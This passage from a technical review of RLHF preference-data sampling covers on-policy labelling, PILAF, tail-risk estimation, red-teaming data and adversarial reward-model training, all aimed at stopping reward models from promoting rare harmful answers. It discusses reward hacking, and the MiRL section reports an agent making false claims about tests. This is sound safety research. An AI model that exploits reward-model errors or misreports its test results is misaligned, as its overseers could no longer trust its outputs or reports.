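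Kim and colleagues can drop this assumption by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution that covers the features as evenly as possible. This version converges in two rounds, and the amount of data it needs no longer depends on C(R). In the two-answer example, however, the fixed distribution would give the bad answer half the time, so the method partly relies on deliberately sampling bad responses.

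### Greedy sampling

A learner that always acts on its current estimates may never retry an action it has wrongly scored too low. Theorists often prevent this with optimism, a bonus for actions whose rewards are uncertain. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF with a KL penalty does not need this bonus. The paper's "greedy" learner fits a reward model, trains the KL-penalised policy on it and samples again. Although the learner is called greedy, its policy remains random.

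If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the true reward belongs to a finite set of candidates, every policy that could be optimal gives each response between e^(−1/λ) and e^(1/λ) times its reference probability. Every response the reference policy can produce therefore keeps some probability, so the policy keeps exploring without an exploration bonus. Under the same assumptions, the total penalised shortfall over T rounds grows only with log T, as it does for optimistic methods.

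The bound also contains a factor of e^(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1, 22,000 at 0.1 and about 3 × 10^43 at 0.01. In simulations with six actions, greedy sampling had only slightly more total regret than optimism. But those simulations used λ = 1, and several published RLHF recipes set this weight to 0.01 or less.

The exploration is also only relative to the reference policy. If the reference gives a response once in a million answers, a greedy policy with λ = 0.1 may give it as rarely as 5 times in 100 billion. That is harmless if the reward model has scored a bad response low. It also means that the labels may never check the score. (Wu and colleagues draw one response in each pair from the reference policy, so such a response would still appear at about its original rate.)

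The same paper proves that greedy training can succeed with a single fixed batch that covers the reference policy. At λ = 0.1, however, the number of comparisons the guarantee requires is at least 79 billion divided by the tolerated shortfall, before including a factor for the number of candidate rewards, so the result gives the standard pipeline little practical support.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that these rates look slow because they measure recovery of the whole policy. Kang counts only the true reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward ranks highest. By this measure, the total regret of greedy online RLHF stays below a fixed limit however many rounds it runs. The proof requires that rewards be bounded and that every prompt have one response clearly better than the rest. In Kang's simulations,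 which also had six actions, total regret levelled off after about 100 rounds.

The limit can be enormous. For pairwise comparisons, it contains a factor of e^(8B/λ), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring. With B = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, this factor is about 2 × 10^17.

Kang's measure also doesn't count harmful answers that rank second. In the earlier example, the policy still gave dangerous advice 13.6% of the time under a perfect reward model, but this regret would be zero because safe advice had the highest score. The result is therefore reassuring about a system that always uses the reward model's top choice, but less so about a chatbot that samples its answers.

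### PILAF

Ordinary on-policy sampling draws both responses from the current policy. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) instead aim to choose pairs that align the gradient of the preference loss with the gradient of the true objective, which is the true reward minus the KL penalty.

With ordinary sampling, the two gradients differ because of the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry model. The preference loss compares the probabilities σ(Δr) and σ(Δr̂), whereas the true objective depends on the reward differences Δr and Δr̂. When Δr and Δr̂ are close, σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂) is approximately σ′(Δr̂)(Δr − Δr̂). The slope σ′(Δr̂) is small when a pair's learned rewards are far apart, so the loss gives too little weight to those pairs.

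PILAF compensates by sampling such pairs more often. It uses the reward implied by the current policy, r̂ = λ log(π/π_ref), to define two more policies:

π₊ ∝ π · exp(r̂) and π₋ ∝ π · exp(−r̂)

π₊ moves further from the reference policy than the current policy has, and π₋ moves part of the way back. Half of the pairs contain two responses from the current policy. The other half contain one response from π₊ and one from π₋. In the exact version of the method, a pair's sampling weight is proportional to

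π(y₁) · π(y₂) · (2 + e^Δr̂ + e^(−Δr̂))

The expression in brackets equals 1/σ′(Δr̂), so it cancels the unwanted slope. The two gradients then agree up to a second-order error.

Feng and colleagues make this practical by dropping the normalising factors and applying the rule to each token. They set the logits of π₊ to (1 + λ) times the current model's logits minus λ times the reference model's, and the logits of π₋ to (1 − λ) times the current model's plus λ times the reference model's. A pair requires three forward passes on average instead of two, but no extra labels.

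In the second round of the two-answer example, PILAF would raise the share of mixed pairs from 18% to 27% if applied to whole answers. It makes no difference in the first round, because the current policy and the reference policy are the same, so a response too rare to appear in the first batch is just as likely to be missing under PILAF.

Feng and colleagues tested the method by training Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts with λ = 0.1. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labelled the pairs and scored the final policies. The researchers collected a large batch of pairs before each round of iterative DPO, and new pairs at every training step of online DPO. The iterative DPO results below are for the second round.

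| Sampling method | Reward, iterative | KL, iterative | Reward, online | KL, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of 8 by implied reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| One from current, one from reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF had the highest reward in both settings and the best overall objective after subtracting the KL penalty. In the iterative setting, it matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. The method that drew one response from the reference policy earned the lowest rewards, although it would produce the most mixed pairs in the two-answer example. It also used a different loss, so its sampling may not explain the low rewards. Pairs that are best for improving average quality may not be the best for exposing a rare error.

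The same Skywork model labelled the data and evaluated the policies, so the experiment could not reveal any errors in its scoring. PILAF's policies also drifted 15 to 25 nats from the reference policy, which is far enough to produce only responses of a kind that the reference policy would produce one time in a million.

### The experimental case for on-policy samples

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an earlier empirical case for on-policy samples in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They varied how recent a policy's training samples were, and found that more recent samples usually led to faster learning and higher reward. More recent samples helped a lot when the reward favoured very short answers, which the reference policy seldom gave, but made little difference when the reward favoured answers of about average length.

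A reward model fitted to the original preference data scored those fresh samples, and nobody labelled them. The experiments therefore support training on the policy's own responses, which standard RLHF already does, but they don't test whether fresh labels correct the reward model. Their main finding is that on-policy training is good at moving a policy towards rare responses with high scores, which is a risk when the reward model scores those responses too highly.

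More recent experiments use fresh labels. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a reward model as the judge and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The original model scored 32.0%. Three passes of DPO over offline data raised this to 41.3%, while three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. On TL;DR, on-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while five passes over the first round's data soon stopped helping and eventually made the model worse. The on-policy model had five times as many labelled pairs in the TL;DR comparison, so some of its advantage may have come from having more data.

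Kim and colleagues also tested REBEL, which fits differences in reward directly and uses the previous round's policy as the new reference. Its win rate rose to 43.8% in the third round but fell to 42.9% by the fifth. They say it fell because repeated resets compound the effect of the same reward until the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring response. A version that subtracted the reward already built into the policy was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

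In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) find similar risks in theory. They mainly study IPO, letting the learned policy influence the next round's samples and reference policy. If judges' preferences are circular, aggressive updates with mostly on-policy samples can make the policy oscillate indefinitely. If preferences are strongly ordered, the policy can collapse towards a few responses. This matters for safety because a policy that keeps giving the same answer produces pairs from which judges can learn very little. They also identify settings that guarantee stability.

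### Harm that appears before or outside the labels

Fresh labels correct an error in the reward model only after the policy has started to exploit it. This may do little damage if labellers see the bad answers before the developer releases the model. But the last update always comes after the last batch of labels, so the final policy may exploit an error that no labeller has seen. The developer can test for this by sampling from the final policy. If 1,000 pairs contain no harmful answers among their 2,000, the developer can be 95% confident that less than about 0.15% of the policy's answers to prompts like those in the test are harmful.

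Such a test could have helped in the clinical-notes experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues. Eight notes from the original model would probably have contained no invented vital signs, while eight from the trained model would have had an 83% chance of containing some. By then, though, about a fifth of the trained model's notes had the defect.

One round may also not be enough if the reward model overrates several kinds of bad answer. Suppose it overrates many equally rare styles by different amounts, and the most overrated style makes up 90% of the policy's output. At λ = 0.1, a batch of 100,000 pairs contains at least ten examples of any other style that scores within about 1 point of the top style. At λ = 0.01, a style must score within about 0.1 points of the top style to appear that often. A weaker penalty makes the policy concentrate more on a single error, so labellers may have to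 correct the errors one round at a time. If the reward model generalises from one harmful style to the others, fewer rounds will be enough.

A response that is rare under every round's policy may never get a label. Five rounds of 100,000 pairs contain a million responses. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million in every round, there is a 37% chance that labellers never see it. At one in ten million, the chance is 90%. Such an answer adds almost nothing to regret, so a policy that sometimes gives it can still satisfy all of these guarantees. But if the deployed model gives a billion answers to similar prompts, the one-in-a-million answer will appear about 1,000 times.

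New samples from the policy don't help with prompts that the developer never includes. Tang and colleagues split the amplification factor into a part for the change in prompts and a part for the change in policy. On-policy sampling can bring the policy part down to 1, but it leaves the prompt part unchanged. If a kind of request makes up one in a million labelled prompts but 1% of prompts after release, the prompt part is about 10. The policy could then often answer those requests harmfully while its answers to the labelled prompts look fine.

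The judge may also share the reward model's mistake. Human labels are slow and expensive, so on-policy experiments usually rely on an AI judge, as in the work of Feng and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues assume that the judge's labels reflect the true preferences, and say that if they don't, the learned preferences converge to the judge's own. With q = 10^-6 and λ = 0.1, if the judge prefers the gas instructions to safety advice in 80% of comparisons, the trained policy gives the instructions about half the time. More labels from that judge only make the reward model reproduce the judge's error more accurately.

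## Adding low-reward responses to the data on purpose

On-policy sampling can miss bad answers that stay rare in every round. Such an answer can keep a badly wrong score and become common later if the developer weakens the penalty or trains for longer. Some researchers therefore collect bad answers on purpose.

An experiment by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, suggests that ordinary training can miss many answers that a reward model overrates. They looked for answers that the reward model scored above average but a stronger "gold" reward model scored about two standard deviations below average. A policy trained on the first reward model for three times the optimal number of steps gave such answers to only 1.3% of test prompts. A policy trained specifically to find them, with four attempts per prompt, found one for every test prompt.

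### What a small share buys

Suppose a class of harmful answers has reference probability q = 10^-6, and a developer wants labellers to see about 100 examples. Each pair contains two responses, so sampling from the reference policy takes about 50 million pairs. If 1% of the responses come instead from a source that always produces such answers, 5,000 pairs are enough. If that source succeeds only one time in ten, the developer needs 50,000 pairs, still a thousandth of the original number.

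The table applies this to the two-answer example, with λ = 0.1 and a source that always gives the bad answer.

| Share of responses from the source | Pairs needed for 100 bad answers | Average reward error needed for the bad answer to take over | Pairs with two ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 million | 0.0000026 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 0.0026 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 0.026 | 98% |
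| 10% | 500 | 0.26 | 81% |
| 50% | 100 | 1.3 | 25% |

For the bad answer to make up 90% of the policy's output, the reward model must still overrate it by 2.60. But the average error now weights that mistake by the answer's share of the data instead of its probability under the reference policy. If the share is 1%, the mistake adds 0.026 to the average error, so a reward model with an average error below 0.026 cannot cause this failure.

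Making the reference policy safer also no longer makes the data less safe. When a fixed 1% of the data comes from another source, a bad answer that is rarer under the reference policy is harder to promote but no harder to label. At q = 10^-12, the average error has to reach 0.04 to promote the bad answer.

A developer who already has a dataset can add 100 pairs to it instead of rebuilding it. If each pair has one bad answer and one ordinary one, labellers get the same 100 examples. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the bad answers make up only 0.05% of the responses, but this is 500 times their share under the reference policy.

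### Deciding which answers need it

These calculations assume that the developer knows q. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, n samples nearly always give an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

Larger samples reveal many harmful answers that ordinary tests miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, and compared each model's most likely answer to each request with 10,000 random samples.

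| Model | Requests with a harmful top answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers. With 500 samples, they can estimate rates of around 10^-4, where plain sampling would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful answers. Overall, the method matched the 10,000-sample estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

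But 10,000 samples cannot confirm an estimate much below 10^-4, and the dangerous band calculated earlier for λ = 0.05 lies below about five in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, but in transformers with one to four layers, and for a single token being the model's top choice. Even there, methods that search for triggering inputs often gave estimates of zero, while the strongest existing alternative tended to overestimate. Their method was less biased, though they note that a cautious auditor might prefer the overestimates.

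Another approach is to extrapolate from a small set of test requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test request is to produce a harmful output, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the worst request in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the method assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution, and Angell and colleagues found that just rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For now, developers mostly have to choose which harmful answers to collect based on how bad they would be, without knowing how rare they are.

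### Accuracy on ordinary answers

Adding a small share of bad responses does little direct damage to the reward model's accuracy on ordinary ones. If the added responses make up a share *a* of the data and the average error over all responses is ε, the average error on ordinary responses is at most ε/(1 − *a*), which is 1.01ε when *a* is 1%. At that share, with a fixed labelling budget, 98% of the pairs still compare two ordinary responses, so estimates based on those pairs become only about 1% noisier. If half the responses are added ones, only a quarter of the pairs compare two ordinary responses, and the noise doubles.

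A greater danger is that the reward model can't distinguish the new bad answers from good ones. In the earlier example with two features, the reward model gave 2 points for step-by-step detail and did not detect dangerous wording in a rare style. Suppose the developer adds correctly labelled comparisons between refusals and dangerous instructions in that style, until they make up 2% of the comparisons that determine the score for detail. The best fit lowers that score only from 2 to 1.85, so the instructions still score 1.85 points higher than a refusal. If they make up half, the score falls to −0.14. The instructions then score slightly lower than a refusal, but the reward model also no longer rewards detail in answers to harmless questions.

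If the network has a feature that identifies danger in the rare style, it can fit both sets of comparisons exactly, and a small share of bad answers is enough. So the network's existing features may matter more than how many bad answers the developer adds.

The reward model can also learn to penalise traits of the source instead of harm. If every harmful answer in the data comes from a model that writes clumsily, the reward model can fit the labels by penalising clumsy writing. It would then score new samples from that source accurately but still overrate a fluent harmful answer.

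### People, weaker models and adversaries

Red-teaming obtains bad answers by changing the prompts. *Jagged Judges* (2026) describes the red-team part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data as multi-turn conversations in which a person tries to get harmful content from an assistant. Judges have to consider the whole conversation, because a final reply that looks harmless alone may complete a harmful request. The assistant writes the replies, so the failures are ones that a real model produces, but people find only the failures they think to look for. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often don't disclose their red-teaming methods, which makes the methods hard to compare.

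Reward models trained on safety data of this kind can still score bad answers above good ones. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, found such errors in reward models they trained on 42,537 pairs from HH-RLHF and on 75,077 pairs from BeaverTails, another safety dataset.

Weaker models are a cheaper source of low-reward responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) built 21 preference datasets in which the preferred and rejected answers came from models of different sizes, and found that a larger gap in quality between the answers strongly predicted a better model after training. Pairing answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the trained model worse, perhaps because even the rejected answers were better than that model's own. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that pairs from two weak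 models also improved reasoning.

These experiments measured general ability, not harm. A weak model makes many mistakes, but it may be unable to write the working gas instructions that the reward model needs in its training data. An untuned version of the developer's own model is a more promising source of such responses, since it has the same knowledge but has not been trained to refuse.

A developer can also train a model to answer badly. Bukharin and colleagues trained an adversarial policy by rewarding it for answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. They added about 1,000 of its answers to the preference data, each labeled as worse than an ordinary answer, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the adversarial policy no longer succeeded, and RLHF with the new reward model could run for three times as many steps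 before reward hacking began.

This method needs no extra human labels, but it relies on disagreement between reward models to identify bad answers. In a test that used a gold reward model to measure quality, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for the adversary's answers and −0.05 for ordinary ones. If both reward models made the same error, they would not disagree, so nothing would steer the adversary toward it. The answers it found included text without punctuation and text with random words in the middle, which are poor but not dangerous.

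### Editing answers that already have labels

Developers can also rewrite harmful answers that labellers have already rejected. A rewritten answer can keep its label if its meaning hasn't changed. Rewriting each of 100 rejected answers in 1,000 styles would give 100,000 bad examples without further labelling.

Keeping the old label may be more reliable than asking labellers for a new one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings of prompts with the same dangerous content could differ by 100 points when only the wording changed. If labellers rate an odd style as less harmful, collecting more of their labels will teach the reward model the same mistake.

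Pathmanathan and Huang tested a related method, REFORM. For the 5% of training pairs that their reward model fitted best, they generated new good answers that it scored too low and bad answers that it scored too high. The bad answers came from a model trained on reversed preferences, so that they would be reliably bad. After they retrained the reward model on these examples, its accuracy generally fell less when another model added padding, capital letters, repetition or spelling mistakes to the test answers. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs stayed about the same, which supports the claim that a modest number of targeted examples need not harm performance elsewhere.

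Random edits found overrated bad answers about as well as REFORM's more elaborate search. REFORM's main advantage was finding underrated good answers. The paper measured how the reward models ranked answers and the general quality of policies trained with those models, so it gives only indirect evidence that rare harmful outputs would become rarer.

### A few unsafe demonstrations

Experiments on simulated robots measure harm more directly. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reference policy trained to imitate high-reward runs regardless of how unsafe they were, then fine-tunes it on 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones. At each step of a run, the method pairs the recorded action with one sampled from the current policy, and labels the recorded action as better if the run was safe and worse if it was unsafe. A DPO loss trains the policy on these pairs, and a supervised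 loss on the safe runs helps it keep its skill.

The reference policy exceeded the safety limit in all 12 control tasks, averaging 5.65 times the limit. After PREFINE, the average fell to 0.36 times the limit, and the policy exceeded it in only one task. A policy that imitated the safe runs exceeded the limit in six tasks, so good examples alone were not enough, although PREFINE also differed in its starting point and its loss. However, PREFINE also reduced the average normalised reward from 0.87 to 0.65.

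Twenty bad runs per task were enough for a large effect, but the reference policy was already behaving unsafely. The result therefore supports using a few bad examples to remove a common behaviour. It doesn't test whether such examples can stop training from promoting a behaviour the reference policy almost never shows.

### Failures from the model's own logs

Logs of a model's own work are another source of examples of bad behaviour. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent on 2,017 terminal tasks and used other models to flag and classify its mistakes. Eight common types, such as making false claims about tests, accounted for 52.1% of the 12,746 wrong steps.

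They then restarted the agent from points just before these mistakes. It earned a reward only if it completed the task and a judge model confirmed that it had avoided the mistake in its next few steps. This is reinforcement learning rather than preference training, but it uses the same idea as targeted sampling, because the agent practises the situations where it fails without waiting for them to recur. The method needed only 219 restart points.

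On restart points it had not trained on, the agent repeated the four measured mistakes 43% to 57% less often on average, depending on the judge. The rate of false claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% according to the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to a different one. The agent also beat TMax, the recipe without a KL penalty described earlier, on one terminal benchmark and roughly matched it on another.

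The exception was printing a binary file as text, which was already rare at about 4% and stayed at about 5%. TMax, which rewarded only task completion, raised this mistake to 21.9%. Rarity may be part of the reason it didn't fall, because each training group contained 16 attempts, so at 4.1% about half of the groups would contain no example to penalise. Nearly half of all wrong steps belonged to less common types that the method did not target, and a failure that happens once in a million steps would probably not appear in these logs. Logs are therefore a good source of failures that the model already makes often, but on-policy sampling would also catch those.

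### Toxic text in pretraining

The text used in pretraining affects whether a reward model can recognise a harmful answer. Many developers filter toxic text out of their pretraining data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects later training. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then fine-tuned the models and trained them with DPO. The table gives the models' toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts.

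| Prompts | Toxic share in pretraining | Pretrained model | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxigen | 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Toxigen | 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| Real Toxicity Prompts | 0% | 31.2 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| Real Toxicity Prompts | 10% | 46.1 | 25.8 | 13.0 |

The model pretrained on toxic text was the more toxic of the two before DPO and much the less toxic afterward. DPO used a public set of general comparisons, so the extra toxic text in pretraining didn't change which answers the judges saw. The more likely explanation is that the model had learned a clearer representation of toxicity. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activations detected toxic text more accurately, which supports this. A few targeted labels can correct one kind of answer without disturbing the rest only if the model represents that kind of answer clearly. The benefit shrank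 when toxic text reached 20% of the pretraining data, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

Dangerous knowledge differs from abusive language because a model that never learns how to make the gas can't give working instructions in any style. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering remains the safer option for dangerous capabilities, because developers lack robust safeguards to add after pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) agrees with Li and colleagues that toxic text can help, but also suggests filtering out especially harmful examples of model behaviour. In its experiments, adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved alignment more than only removing discussion of misbehaving ones.

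Developers can combine filtering with targeted training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering harmful content out of the pretraining data, then training a separate safety model on data chosen for that purpose. The safety model is then used as one of two teachers for the final model. A developer could also filter the policy's pretraining data but build the reward model on a model that was pretrained on unfiltered data and is never released. The reward model could then recognise dangerous answers that the policy cannot write.

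### When no dataset is safe

Adding bad responses works for the kinds that the developer includes. Fluri and colleagues prove that in some cases, no such additions can make the data safe by their definition, which requires every reward model with low average error to lead to low regret. Without a penalty, no data distribution is safe at error level ε if at least 1/ε policies have high regret and no two of them share any responses.

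With ε = 0.001, a thousand harmful styles are enough, each with a policy that always uses it. The rarest style makes up at most a thousandth of the data, so a reward model can overrate it enough for its policy to win while staying within the permitted average error.

Real datasets reach this limit sooner, because most of their responses are not harmful. If harmful answers make up 1% of the data, eleven styles of harmful answer are enough to leave at least one with a share below 0.001. Collecting more pairs in the same proportions does not raise that share.

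A KL penalty makes the limit less severe. In the two-answer example with λ = 0.1, the failure requires the reward model to overestimate a style with q = 10^-6 by 2.60, so it fits within the tolerance only if that style's share of the data is below ε/2.60. Ruling out every distribution would then take about 2,600 styles instead of a thousand. If the reward model can't give any style a lead of 1.60, this failure is impossible under any data distribution. The limit applies in full to recipes that drop the penalty but still use a learned reward.

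The usual reply is that reward models generalise across styles, so a developer doesn't need to cover each one separately. If a thousand styles fell into 20 families, and the reward model's scores for the styles within each family always moved together, the developer would only have to cover the 20 families. Giving each family just over 0.1% of the data would take about 2% of all responses.

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) consider people who want different things but all object to unsafe behaviour so strongly that it outweighs everything else. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the learned reward ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one. In their simulations, this ranking held even when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, although the reward model then favoured that group's other preferences. The theorem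 doesn't rely on generalisation because it assumes that the data leave no gaps, whereas the reply to Fluri and colleagues has to work where there are gaps.

That reply holds only if the network detects the harm in a style that no labeller has rated and penalises it more than it rewards detail and fluency. The network must also have learned from the labels to penalise the harm itself rather than the wording in which it usually appears. The evidence on translated and reformatted answers suggests that these conditions often hold partly, with a weaker signal in unfamiliar text.

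A developer can test the reply by leaving some styles out of the reward model's training data and checking that harmful answers in those styles still score below refusals. But passing this test in 20 randomly chosen styles shows with 95% confidence only that the reward model fails in fewer than about 14% of styles. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 styles without a failure. Even then, RL training favours the styles that score highest, so the policy could still learn one of the few in which the reward model fails.
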